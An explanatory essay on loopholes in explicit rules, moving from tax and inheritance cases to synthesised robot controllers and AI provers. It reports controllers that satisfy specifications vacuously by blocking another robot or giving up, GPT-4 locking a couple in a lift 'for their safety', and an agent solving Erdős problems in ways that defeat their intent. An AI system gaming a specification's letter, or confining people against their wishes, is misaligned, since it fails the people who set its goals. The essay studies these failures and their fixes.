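The majority's view in *Riggs v. Palmer* took time to prevail. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts, most American courts at first rejected it because they feared judicial overreach. An early law review article, *Self-Made Heirship Through Murder*, found that state courts were sharply divided. In one state, judges unanimously reversed a unanimous decision after a rehearing.

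A principle can cover cases that a patch would miss. Suppose the legislature had responded to Elmer by barring anyone who kills a testator from inheriting under that testator's will. Many years later, a man who was criminally responsible for his mother-in-law's death stood to receive her estate through his wife's, after his wife also died. The patch would not have stopped him, because he was claiming under his wife's estate. But a New York court applied the principle from *Riggs* and refused him the property, according to the New York Appellate Digest's summary of the ruling.

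Elmer may never have thought about the wording of the statutes. He wanted the farm, and the lawmakers had left out an exception that would have stopped him from getting it.

### A company that lasted six days

Evelyn Gregory's tax plan, by contrast, followed the wording of a statute step by step. Gregory owned all of a company called United Mortgage, which owned 1,000 valuable shares in another company, Monitor. If United had sold the shares, it would have paid tax on the profit, and Gregory would have paid a further tax when she took the money out as a dividend. In September 1928, she did this instead:

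1. On 18 September, she set up a new company, Averill.
2. Within three days, United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its own shares to Gregory.
3. On 24 September, Averill dissolved and passed the Monitor shares to Gregory, who immediately sold them for $133,333.33.

Under the Revenue Act of 1928, a shareholder owed no tax on receiving shares under "a plan of reorganization". The act defined a reorganisation to include a transfer of part of a company's assets to another company, if the first company or its shareholders controlled the second immediately afterwards. United had transferred part of its assets to Averill, which Gregory controlled, so she treated the Averill shares as tax-free. When Averill dissolved, she declared a gain of $76,007.88, after deducting part of what she had paid for her United shares. Most of this gain qualified for a lower tax rate.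 The tax authorities demanded another $10,678.16.

The Board of Tax Appeals, a specialist tribunal, sided with Gregory. Steenhagen (1932) wrote in *Gregory v. Commissioner* that a statute so meticulously drafted "must be interpreted as a literal expression of the ...". The Board reasoned that Averill was a real company, however briefly it existed, and that Congress had not given tax officials a general power to recognise companies in some cases and ignore them in others.

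An appeal court reversed this decision, although Learned Hand (1934), in *Helvering v. Gregory*, accepted much of Gregory's argument. He wrote that anyone may arrange their affairs to pay less tax and that "there is not even a patriotic duty to increase one's taxes". He agreed that Averill had been a real company. But he held that a sentence can mean more than its words, as a melody is more than its notes. Congress had wanted to let businesses rearrange their holdings without an immediate tax bill, and Gregory's transfer had nothing to do with running a business.

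The Supreme Court unanimously upheld that ruling in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Justice George Sutherland set aside Gregory's motive and considered only what she had done. He found some support in the text, because the exemption covered transfers made under a *plan* of reorganisation, which he took to mean a plan to reorganise a company's business. Averill had never had any business and existed to pass some shares to Gregory and then be dissolved.

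In his article *Helvering v. Gregory*, Polito (2014) argues that Hand was wrong, because the statute never mentioned a business purpose. In Polito's view, Hand assumed that the law's normal policy was to tax company profits twice, once in the company and once in the shareholder's hands, and used that policy to override the text. Polito describes American tax law as a compromise between people who disagreed about double taxation. The wording is the best evidence of what they agreed on, he argues, so a judge who enforces one side's purpose undoes the compromise. The article opens with Hand's own warning that a judge who works out what the government would have intended comes close to substituting personal views.

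If he is right, a rule written by a group may have no single purpose for a loophole to defeat. But he does not want courts to abandon Hand's requirement now. Tax regulations have since adopted it, and Congress has had many chances to remove it. Congress has also added conditions that Gregory's transfer would not have met, including a ban on using such a transfer mainly as a "device" for paying out profits.

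### General rules against avoidance

Legislators who close tax loopholes one at a time face the same difficulty as the office manager who banned mats, so some countries have adopted general anti-avoidance rules.

In the United States, courts developed *Gregory* and later cases into the **economic substance doctrine**, which denies tax benefits to transactions that achieve little else. Courts disagreed about the exact test until Congress wrote one into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. Gregory's plan would probably have failed on both counts. If a transaction fails the test, the taxpayer owes the unpaid tax plus a penalty of 20% of it, or 40% if the tax return did not adequately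 disclose the transaction.

Congress left it to the courts to decide when the doctrine is relevant. This matters for tax credits. If the government offers a credit for installing solar panels, a household that installs them mainly for the credit is doing what Congress wanted, but a court that looked only for a non-tax motive could mistake this for avoidance.

The United Kingdom's general anti-abuse rule, which Parliament enacted in 2013, applies to arrangements that have a tax advantage as one of their main purposes and are "abusive", meaning that nobody could reasonably regard them as a reasonable course of action. Under this "double reasonableness" test, the rule does not apply if another reasonable person could accept the scheme, even if the judge considers it unreasonable. Relevant circumstances include whether the results fit the policy behind the tax provisions, whether the steps are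 contrived, and whether the taxpayer meant to exploit shortcomings in the provisions.

The tax authority has to prove that an arrangement is abusive, and it must first ask an independent panel for an opinion. Since 2016, it has been able to add a penalty of 60% of the tax at stake. The test is meant to exempt doubtful cases. If it had applied to Gregory, she could have cited the Board's decision as evidence that reasonable people disagreed about her plan.

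These rules are also written down, but their conditions refer to the purposes of taxpayers or of other rules, so they work only if somebody can identify those purposes. The office manager could likewise forbid any plan that no reasonable person would consider a reasonable way to deal with a spill, but the robot could follow that rule only if it could identify the purpose of the spill rule.

### What literal reading protects

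People who may face punishment need to know in advance what the law forbids. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for moving a stolen aeroplane across state lines. The statute covered cars, trucks, motorcycles and any other "self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". Read literally, those words could include an aeroplane, but the court reasoned that ordinary people would take them to mean vehicles that travel on land. Hart suggests that judges who seem mechanical may think it fairer, in criminal cases, to use the meaning that would first occur to an ordinary person.

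A judge who interprets rules by their purpose can reply that this protects someone who crosses a line by accident better than someone who has worked out exactly where it is. Gregory almost certainly knew that Averill had no business, but she may not have expected that to matter. In the 1870s, the Supreme Court had said that a man could legally avoid the stamp duty on a $20 cheque by writing two cheques for $10.

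Literal reading also limits officials. Gray and Steenhagen both feared that judges or tax collectors would gain powers that the legislature had not given them. Purposive judges answer that they are carrying out the legislature's decision, since the legislature could not describe every case in advance. They can add that literal reading also transfers power, to whoever is best at finding gaps and can afford good lawyers. Neither answer fully meets Polito's objection, because a judge choosing between several plausible purposes may pick the one he or she prefers.

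Literal reading also makes the law more predictable. The classic British example is the Duke of Westminster's case, reported in 1936. The Duke signed deeds promising his gardener and other servants weekly payments for seven years. He could deduct these payments from his taxable income, but not wages. The gardener was legally free to claim his full wages as well, but everyone expected him to take only the amount by which his wages exceeded the payments. The House of Lords ruled for the Duke by four votes to one. Lord Tomlin said that people are entitled to arrange their affairs to pay less tax. Lord Atkin, dissenting, thought the payments were really wages.

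The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes similarly held that when the law draws a line, a case falls on one side of it or the other, and that people may go right up to it. Robert Jackson, a government tax lawyer who later joined the Supreme Court, complained in *Equity in the Administration of Federal Taxes* that putting form above substance had comforted "every tax trickster". Predictability helps honest taxpayers plan, but it also lets avoiders know that their schemes will work. In the *Ramsay* case of 1981, the House of Lords began to judge a prearranged series of steps as a whole. This made elaborate schemes riskier, but it may also leave people with ordinary business reasons for a complicated transaction less certain of their tax.

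### What the law adds to the wording

A judge can respond to a loophole after seeing it, so the rule's writers don't have to predict it. The judge's decision also applies to the person who found the loophole. If New York had only amended its statutes after the murder, the amendment would have stopped anyone who later tried what Elmer did, but probably not Elmer himself. When a robot is controlled only by a rule, nobody looks under the mat and decides that the floor is still wet.

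Judgement after the event is a weak deterrent without a penalty. Suppose a scheme would save $100,000 in tax and costs $10,000 in fees, and let *p* be the probability that officials discover it and a court strikes it down. If the taxpayer then has to pay only the original tax, the expected gain in dollars is

100,000(1 − *p*) − 10,000,

which is positive whenever *p* is below 90%. A penalty of 40% of the unpaid tax reduces the expected gain to

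90,000 − 140,000*p*,

which is positive only when *p* is below about 64%. With a bare rule, *p* is zero and the scheme always pays. If a machine can find schemes more cheaply than a lawyer, even the penalty has to overcome a larger gain.

Penalties work on people because people already care about money and freedom. A penalty affects a robot's behavior only if the designer builds it in, for example by subtracting it from a score. The judge's verdict then becomes part of the score and has the same weakness as the theorem prover's verdicts in Pac-Man's training.

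Legislators can also amend a rule once they learn how people have exploited it. Amendments take time, and avoiders can search each one for new loopholes, but repeated amendments can improve the rule. This approach works best when avoiders are few or slow to adapt.

Gregory created Averill because she wanted to keep more of the $133,333.33. That motive did not come from the Revenue Act, which only determined which ways of keeping the money seemed to be open. Elmer's motive likewise came from outside the law of wills. In the earlier notation for agents that pursue a goal within rules, the law defines the set *C* of permitted plans, and the avoider supplies the goal *U*.

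### Interpretive methods for language models

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) applies legal methods to the written principles that some developers use to train language models. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model uses such principles to criticise and compare answers, and its judgements guide further training. Courts have precedents, appeals and records of what legislators said to keep their interpretations consistent. He, Nadeem and colleagues argue that these training methods lack similar safeguards.

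They begin with a dialogue in which the language model GPT-4 operates a lift under Asimov's Three Laws. It has heard that the city is under strict lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple insist on going to the lobby. GPT-4 decides to lock them in the lift for their safety. When told some time has passed, it lets them out because keeping them there might do more harm than good. Someone who reads a rule for its purpose can also go badly wrong, by pursuing that purpose further than the rule's author would have wanted.

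For their experiments, He and colleagues rewrote 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution as rules such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity". They drew 5,000 test conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Five openly available models judged whether the responses complied with the rules. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy,

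*D* = −Σ *P*(*y*) log *P*(*y*),

where *P*(*y*) is the share of judges who give verdict *y*. With yes-or-no verdicts and logarithms to base 2, *D* is 0 if all five judges agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested. For two of those rules, the share was more than 85%. One of the two required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

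The team then told the models how to interpret the rules, using 12 strategies based on legal practice. A "narrow" strategy resembled literal reading, a "broad" one resembled purposive reading, and the other ten came from more detailed legal maxims. In conversations where the narrow and broad strategies gave opposite verdicts, all five models tended to side with the broad reading when given no strategy, though for some rules most models leaned toward the narrow one. On the five rules that caused the most disagreement, entropy was highest or nearly highest when the models had no strategy. A shared strategy therefore usually reduced disagreement, although only a few of the strategies did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

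A further experiment changed the rules instead of the readers. One model judged each conversation 12 times, once with each strategy, and another proposed rewordings of the rules to bring the verdicts closer together. The researchers tried both prompting the second model repeatedly and training it with a reward for agreement and for small edits. The table shows the best revisions, with the rules shortened.

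| Original duty | Revised duty | Average *D* before | Average *D* after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, speech and religion | contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| minimise overall threats to humanity | prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
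| minimise long-term risks for humanity | prioritise actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Disagreement fell sharply, and most of the seven people who checked these revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. But the first three revisions replace a duty to do something with a ban. A strict reader might say that a soup recipe breaks the original rule because it doesn't oppose torture, but nobody would say that the recipe condones torture. Disagreement may therefore have fallen partly because the revisions settled whether a rule applied to ordinary conversations. The new wording is also easier to satisfy, since a neutral answer to someone who praises torture might comply with it, while the original required opposition.

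He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent. Their method could help a designer find loopholes, since narrow and broad readers would probably disagree about whether a mat over a puddle satisfies "no liquid may be visible". But the designer could remove that disagreement by requiring a dry floor or by explicitly allowing covered liquid. Either change would bring *D* to zero for the mat, but only the first would get the floor dry.

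## Controllers built automatically from logical specifications

Unlike the judges in Gregory's tax case, who could ask what a corporate reorganisation was for, a program that builds controllers from logical formulas has only the formulas to work with. It can find loopholes in them without any training, reward or motive.

In **reactive synthesis**, an engineer writes a logical specification of what a controller must do, and a tool either constructs a controller that meets it or reports that none exists. Researchers have used this method to build robot controllers and chip components such as arbiters, which control which of several devices may use a shared resource. The result is correct by construction, but only relative to the specification, as Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019) stress in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*.

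### From a formula to a controller

Few controllers can succeed whatever happens around them. A delivery robot, for example, can't deliver anything if somebody blocks the only corridor forever. A specification therefore includes assumptions, *A*, about the behavior of the environment, which is everything the controller doesn't control. It also includes guarantees, *G*, that the controller must meet if those assumptions hold. The tool treats the task as a game in which the environment chooses the inputs, such as sensor readings, and the controller chooses the outputs. It looks for a controller strategy that makes "*A* implies *G*" true whatever inputs the environment chooses.

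The formulas use temporal operators, which relate one step of a run to later steps. Logicians usually write the four needed here as G, F, X and W, but words are easier to read.

- **always** *p*: *p* holds now and at every later step.
- **eventually** *p*: *p* holds now or at some later step.
- **next** *p*: *p* holds at the next step.
- *p* **unless** *q*: *p* holds at every step until *q* does, or forever if *q* never does.

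"Always eventually *p*" means that *p* keeps recurring, so that however long a run has lasted, *p* will hold again.

In logic, "*A* implies *G*" is false only when *A* is true and *G* is false, so the controller wins in the other three cases.

| | Assumptions hold | Assumptions fail |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees hold | controller wins | controller wins |
| Guarantees fail | controller loses | controller wins |

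The win in the bottom right corner is reasonable if the environment broke the assumptions on its own, since a robot is not to blame for a blocked corridor. But a controller may also win by making the assumptions fail, which is called **vacuous satisfaction**. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares such a controller to a football coach who promises the team's owners a win, provided that no player gets injured. The coach can keep this promise by winning the match or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

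### Granting nothing

Bloem and colleagues show the same thing in a short formula for an arbiter. Let *r* mean that the environment sends a request and *g* that the controller grants one. The specification is

(always eventually *r* ∧ always (*r* → next (¬*r* unless *g*))) → always (*r* → next *g*).

The two assumptions before the last main arrow are that requests keep coming and that, after each request, the environment sends no more until it receives a grant. The guarantee is that every request gets a grant at the next step.

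The obvious controller grants each request one step later. A controller that never grants anything also makes the formula "*A* implies *G*" true, because *A* is then always false. If the environment never sends a request, or sends one and then waits forever for a grant, it breaks the first assumption, because requests don't keep coming. If it sends another request before receiving a grant, it breaks the second.

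Bloem and colleagues accept that an engineer might want this if the environment really is adversarial. Usually, though, the environment is the rest of the same machine, which the engineer also wants to work.

### Two robots in a maze

In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) tried slugs, a widely used synthesis tool, on a slightly larger problem. Two robots share a maze of six cells, arranged in two rows of three. Walls separate the upper and lower cells on the left and right, so the robots can only move between rows through the middle.

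| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Upper row** | our robot's goal | passage | other robot's goal |
| **Lower row** | other robot's goal and starting place | passage | our robot's goal and starting place |

The other robot moves first in each round, and neither robot may enter an occupied cell. Our robot must keep visiting both of its goals. It can't if the other robot stays in the passage forever, so the specification assumes that the other robot keeps visiting both of its own goals.

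Majumdar and colleagues had this strategy in mind:

1. Our robot waits in the lower right until the other robot has gone through the passage to the upper row.
2. It enters the lower middle cell and waits there until the other robot reaches the upper right.
3. It goes up through the passage to the upper left.
4. The robots return to the lower row in the same way.

The strategy that slugs produced starts similarly. If the other robot enters the passage, ours waits for it to reach the upper row, then moves to the lower left, one of the other robot's goals, and stays there forever. If the other robot doesn't set off at once, ours moves into the lower middle cell and stays there, trapping the other robot in its corner. Our robot never reaches the upper left in either case. But the other robot can't keep visiting its goals either, so the assumption is false and the controller wins.

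Majumdar and colleagues write that such controllers "satisfy the letter of the specification but not its intent", and tools like slugs produce them regularly. They also tested larger mazes, with up to 20 rows or 63 columns, and the usual algorithm returned a blocking controller for all five sizes they report. They then allowed the other robot to move two cells at a time and jump over ours, which made blocking impossible. The goals and the algorithm stayed the same, but the algorithm now had to find controllers that reached the goals. As with the boat race, the loophole depended on the surroundings as well as on the specification. Because the original maze makes blocking easy, the five results can't tell us how often specifications in general lead to such controllers.

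### Why the tool blocks the other robot

Slugs calculated which positions are winning and extracted a controller from the result. Nobody trained it to block or rewarded it for blocking, and it did not try out moves in the maze.

Majumdar and colleagues trace the problem to how the usual algorithm builds a controller. The algorithm works backwards from the goals and gives each winning position a rank, and the finished controller chooses moves that lower the rank. In one of their worked examples, a position on the way to the controller's goal has the same rank as one from which the controller can only stop the environment from meeting the assumptions made about it. The controller therefore can't use the ranks to favour reaching its goal over blocking the environment. In this case, the search procedure alone selects among compliant plans.

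A preference for simple controllers would probably make blocking more common, because parking is simple. In the maze with 20 rows, the blocking controller has 64 states (distinct situations it must track), while a controller that leaves the other robot free to reach its goals has 5,799. Bloem and colleagues likewise warn that a tool designed to keep circuits small may exploit whatever the implication leaves open.

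### A forklift that stopped

The same thing has happened with a physical robot. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, built a Lego forklift and synthesised a controller that was supposed to keep delivering cargo between stations. An early version sometimes stopped and never moved again.

Its specification included two assumptions that look harmless: the station sensor keeps the same reading while the forklift stands still, and the forklift eventually leaves the station if it drives forwards. To find the fault, Maoz and Ringert had their tool label every move in the controller with the reason for including it. One possible reason was to prevent the environment from meeting an assumption. The labels showed that the forklift drove forwards at a station and, if it was still there one step later, stopped for good. Standing still froze the sensor reading,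 so the forklift never left the station and the second assumption failed.

They rewrote the second assumption. That controller had only 80 states, but the final ones had about 3,000, too many to inspect by hand.

Assumptions can also fail by accident. The specification assumed that the forklift would meet at most two low obstacles between stations. In one version, an unsteady distance sensor reported more than two, and the forklift drove on and no longer stopped for obstacles, because the formula required nothing of the controller once an assumption was false. The forklift had not caused the assumption to fail, so this is not a loophole in the same sense. Bloem and colleagues describe a similar problem in a hypothetical air traffic system designed for fewer than 100 planes at once, which could stop serving all of them once the 100th arrived.

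### Repairs and what they miss

Slugs already uses a stricter version of "implies", called **strict implication**, which treats safety and liveness conditions differently. A **safety** condition requires that something never happens, so any violation occurs at a definite step. A **liveness** condition requires that something eventually happens, or keeps happening. No finite part of a run can violate one, because the event might still happen later. Under strict implication, the controller must keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions, even if the environment later breaks a liveness assumption.

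Strict implication rules out the arbiter that grants nothing, because it misses a grant one step after the first request, before the environment has violated an assumption. Bloem and colleagues then relax the guarantee to "always (*r* → eventually *g*)". A grant could always come later, so the arbiter never breaks this guarantee at any particular step, and strict implication again allows it to grant nothing. The maze has the same weakness, since visiting a goal again and again is a liveness condition.

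Engineers can also look for the fault in the assumptions. Uri Klein and Amir Pnueli called an environment **well-separated** if the controller cannot force it to break the assumptions made about it. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this that keeps the assumptions but replaces the guarantees with one that nothing could meet. If a controller can still satisfy the specification, it can do so only by making the assumptions fail.

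When a specification fails this test, the engineer has to find better assumptions. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, look for assumptions that the environment can meet no matter what the controller does. In their hardware example, an arbiter must eventually grant every request, but it may not issue a grant immediately after a cancel signal or another grant. If the environment cancels constantly, no arbiter can succeed. Assuming that the environment never cancels would solve this, but the tool could then build an arbiter that ignores cancel signals. Chatterjee et al. consider several less drastic assumptions and conclude that it is hard to define which is best. In the maze, the assumption that the other robot reaches its goals fails their test, because our robot can always park on one of those goals.

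Requiring *A* and *G* to be true together instead would mean the controller had to force the other robot to visit its goals, which it can't do. Fully cooperative synthesis avoids this problem by constructing controllers for both robots at once. Bloem and colleagues object that the resulting controller is guaranteed to work only with that particular partner, which is little use if another team builds the other robot or later changes it.

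Bloem and colleagues also review two compromises. Assume-guarantee synthesis requires each side to work with any partner that satisfies its own specification, but for some specifications no such pair exists, although particular pairs would work. Rational synthesis proposes to each party a strategy it has no incentive to abandon, but this relies on everyone knowing everyone else's goals and accepting the proposals. None of the approaches they compared combined correctness, cooperation and sensible behavior when assumptions fail or success is uncertain.

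### Leaving the other robot a way to succeed

Majumdar and colleagues keep "*A* implies *G*" but also require the controller to be **non-conflicting**, which means that at every point in every run, the environment can still continue in a way that meets its liveness assumptions. The intended maze strategy passes because the other robot can always continue to its next goal. The strategy from slugs fails as soon as our robot parks permanently.

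An engineer can't simply add this requirement to *G*, because the conditions in *G* apply to one run at a time. Suppose our robot waits in the lower left while the other robot stays in the upper right forever. This run could come from a controller that would have moved our robot out of the way if the other robot had started back, or from one that would have kept it there regardless. The other robot could have returned to its goal only with the first controller, but a condition on the run can't distinguish the two, because the run doesn't include what would have happened if the other robot had moved.

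Expressing the requirement takes a logic that covers alternative continuations as well as actual ones. The requirement then becomes "at every point of every run, some continuation reaches the environment's goal".

Majumdar and colleagues built the requirement into the search. Their algorithm repeats its calculations in four nested layers instead of the usual three. For both algorithms, the number of calculation steps is at worst proportional to the square of the number of positions, but theirs was about ten times slower on the mazes. With 20 rows, it took 201 seconds, compared with 21 for the usual algorithm. They point out that the usual algorithm's speed is worthless if its controllers win only by blocking.

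The new requirement also has a gap, which Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge. It requires only that some continuation exists, and the environment may be unable to take it. Suppose the other robot reaches the upper row but must return to the lower left to recharge its battery before going on to the upper right. Our robot may meanwhile have entered the lower middle cell and blocked the way back. The controller still counts as non-conflicting because, in the formal model, the other robot could have gone straight on. Sometimes no non-conflicting controller exists, and Majumdar and colleagues leave open what a tool should do then.

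### Requirements that pass for the wrong reason

Engineers knew about vacuous satisfaction before synthesis tools became practical, because it also occurs in model checking. A model checker tests whether a formula is true of an existing system. The formula "always (request → eventually grant)" is true of any system in which nobody ever sends a request. Beatty and Bryant called this "antecedent failure" in 1994.

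*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) cites a report by Ilan Beer and colleagues that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design. Beer and colleagues added that these passes always point to a real problem in the design, the specification or the description of the environment. Nobody had designed the hardware to get round the formulas, so the figure measures how often gaps appear by accident. It is little evidence of how often a tool that searches for controllers would exploit one.

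**Vacuity checking** catches many of these cases automatically. For a formula such as "always (request → eventually grant)", the method in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) creates a second formula that is true only if no request ever occurs. If the second formula is also true, the original passed vacuously. More general checks test whether a given part of a formula affects the result. They often need only about one extra model-checking run for each part, but can take much more computation if the same part occurs several times.

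These general checks also flag cases that don't matter. In *Vacuity in practice* (2015), Shoham Ben-David and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower check for preconditions that never occur, including ones that unfold over several steps.

*Bounded Loops* (2026) describes vacuity checking as a standard step in commercial model checkers. *LASA* (2025) applies it to security requirements for chips that a language model has written. But *Bounded Loops* finds nothing equivalent for the handwritten checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task. A check that no test has failed, for example, would pass if there were no tests.

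A synthesised controller can satisfy a formula vacuously even when requests arrive. Kress-Gazit and Torfah consider an arbiter that must eventually grant every request from two devices but never grant both at once. One solution alternates between the devices regardless of requests. It meets both conditions, but it also issues grants that neither device requested. Whether that defeats the purpose depends on the application, since traffic lights on a timer work in much the same way.

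Kress-Gazit and Torfah consider this arbiter vacuous because it would also satisfy a stronger specification, such as one that requires regular grants even when nobody asks. In 2017, Roderick Bloem and others developed a form of synthesis that avoids such solutions. Another technique produces a "skeleton" of the controller, with a question mark wherever the specification allows more than one output. An engineer can then see which choices the tool made and add a condition if one of them matters.

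In *Translation of Temporal Logic for Efficient Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis*, Heim and Dimitrova (2024) use "vacuous" in a different sense, to describe a requirement that already follows from the others. They detect such requirements to make synthesis faster.

### A patch that let the controller give up

Conner and colleagues give a recent example in which closing one vacuous loophole opened another. They use slugs to build supervisors, controllers that decide which of a robot's actions to start next and what to do when one fails. In one test case, a coffee machine has a grinder that sometimes fails. No supervisor could guarantee coffee if the grinder could fail every time, so the specification must assume that repeated attempts eventually succeed.

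A natural way to write it is

always eventually (grind → next done).

This assumption requires the part in brackets to be true again and again, but that part is also true at any step when the machine isn't grinding. If the supervisor logs each failure before it tries again, the logging steps satisfy the assumption even if the grinder fails every time.

The obvious patch is to replace "grind" with a flag, "owed", which goes up when grinding starts and comes down only after a success:

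always eventually (owed → next done).

The flag stays up during the logging steps, so they no longer count. But the supervisor controls whether to try again, and if it stops trying after one failure, the flag stays up forever and success never comes. This makes the assumption false, so the supervisor no longer has to make coffee. Strict implication doesn't help, because making coffee is a liveness guarantee. In tests, versions with the flag could produce supervisors stuck in cycles from which they could never reach the goal.

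Conner and colleagues had better results when they removed the assumption and weakened the guarantee, so that the supervisor must repeatedly either reach its goal or encounter a failed action. It has to reach the goal if failures eventually stop, but not if they keep recurring, even if other attempts succeed in between. This version, without the flag, was the only one that produced working supervisors in all six of their comparisons, which covered coffee-making, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated delivery robot and a quadcopter.

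They also check each supervisor after slugs has built it. Their auditing program explores the states the supervisor can reach and looks for dead ends and regions from which the goal is unreachable. If it finds either, the software does not turn the supervisor into a working robot program. This catches a supervisor that can trap itself while formally satisfying its specification. It does not prove that the supervisor is non-conflicting or that the robot will finish its task, since an action may keep failing.

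## AI provers given mathematical statements

Conner and colleagues had to audit their finished supervisors, because a supervisor could satisfy its formula and still never make coffee. A mathematical proof needs no such audit, because if a program proves the statement it was given, that statement is true. But the mathematicians may have written down an easier statement than the one they had in mind, and a program can prove it correctly without settling the one they meant.

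### What a proof checker accepts

Many AI provers write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which definitions, theorems and proofs are all code. A user writes the statement of a theorem and puts the word "sorry" where the proof belongs. The prover replaces "sorry" with a proof, and Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, accepts or rejects the result. The prover gets no credit for a proof that almost works, and no further credit for a second proof of the same theorem.

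A Lean statement is an unusually clear example of an explicit rule because it has exactly one meaning and the kernel checks every step of a proof. In the office kitchen, by contrast, people could argue about what "visible" meant, and a strip of tape could fool the inspector's camera. As long as nobody tampers with Lean's check, the only possible mismatch is between the statement and what its author intended.

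Researchers often treat collections of Lean problems as self-verifying for this reason. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that the kernel certifies only that a proof establishes a formal statement. It cannot check whether the statement matches the original problem. A formal statement that doesn't match the original problem is called a **misformalisation**.

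Some of Lean's conventions make this mistake easy. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero gives zero. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, 1,642 of them open conjectures, includes another example. A contributor defined polynomials with only odd coefficients by requiring the coefficient of every power of *x* to be odd. In Lean, every polynomial has a coefficient for every power, and those above its degree are zero, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so a theorem about all such polynomials would have been vacuously true, like the arbiter's guarantee when no requests arrive.

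### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems scattered through his papers. In 2023, the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched a website that collects them. Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each.

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 test of an AI agent on the 700 problems that the site then listed as open. The agent, built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose rather than Lean. An AI verifier picked out 212 answers that might be correct. Mathematicians graded all but 12 of these, which were too ambiguous to grade, in some cases because the question was open-ended.

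| Mathematicians' verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 graded |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but missed what Erdős meant | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 did not answer the intended question, and many of those were trivial. Of the 13 that did, five seemed to be new, and the other eight had earlier solutions in the literature.

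Most of the misses came from unstated conventions. Bloom's site explains how it uses certain technical terms, but nobody had given the agent those explanations, so it often chose another valid meaning. For example, the "convolution" of two functions *f* and *g* at *n* can mean the sum of *f*(*a*)*g*(*b*) over all pairs of positive whole numbers with *a* + *b* = *n*, or over all pairs with *ab* = *n*. If both functions always equal 1, the convolution at 6 is 5 under the additive definition and 4 under the multiplicative one.

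Other misses came from copying errors or omissions, either on the site or in Erdős's own writing. For problem 75, the agent correctly solved a nontrivial question that the site had copied accurately. But outside experts told the researchers that Erdős had misstated the question in the source paper, so the solution did not answer the question he intended.

All 50 answers fit the literal wording of a problem but defeated its purpose, and the study has no evidence that the agent knew this. The agent resembled the new cleaner who sincerely thinks the manager cares only about appearances. To show knowing exploitation, the researchers would have needed to test which reading the agent thought Erdős meant, as Choi and colleagues did when they asked models how many gold rings a user wanted. The study can't rule out that the agent sometimes noticed the intended reading and ignored it, but missing information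 explains most of the cases well enough.

Many of a prover's correct answers can miss the intended question even if it does not seek out loopholes, because problems with faulty wording can be easier to solve. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 open problems have wording that makes them accidentally easy. A prover that tries equally hard on every problem solves 80 of those and only 18 of the 900 sound ones, so about 82% of its solutions miss the intended question. If a stronger prover solves 95 of the faulty problems and 360 of the sound ones, the share falls to 21%, even though the wording is the same and the prover interprets it just as literally.

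The four-in-five figure therefore depends heavily on how hard the sound problems were. The known misses come to 7% of all 700 problems.

### Three places where a statement can go wrong

*Formal Conjectures* sorts misformalisations by where the error entered. Its contributors had repaired 291 of them.

| Level | What went wrong | Repaired cases |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The original problem was accurate and explicit, but the Lean version differed from it | 252 |
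| Underspecified | The original problem was accurate but left out details | 23 |
| Source | The original text did not state the intended problem | 16 |

Most of the translation errors (140) misrepresented the original, for example by dropping a condition or confusing "for every" with "there is". Another 103 involved the way Lean handles types and operations, as with the odd coefficients, and nine were syntax errors, such as a misplaced bracket.

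Translation errors account for 87% of these repairs, whereas Feng and colleagues mostly found unstated conventions. Their agent worked directly from English, so there was no Lean translation to introduce errors. The 291 cases also include only those that somebody noticed and fixed. A Lean expert who doesn't know the subject will find a translation error easier to fix than a fault in the source, so the table may understate the other two levels.

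The Lean translation of Erdős Problem 480 mistakenly required *m* ≠ 0 instead of *n* ≠ 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite an account by the mathematician Boris Alexeev, whose work using AI systems to formalise Erdős problems revealed the error.

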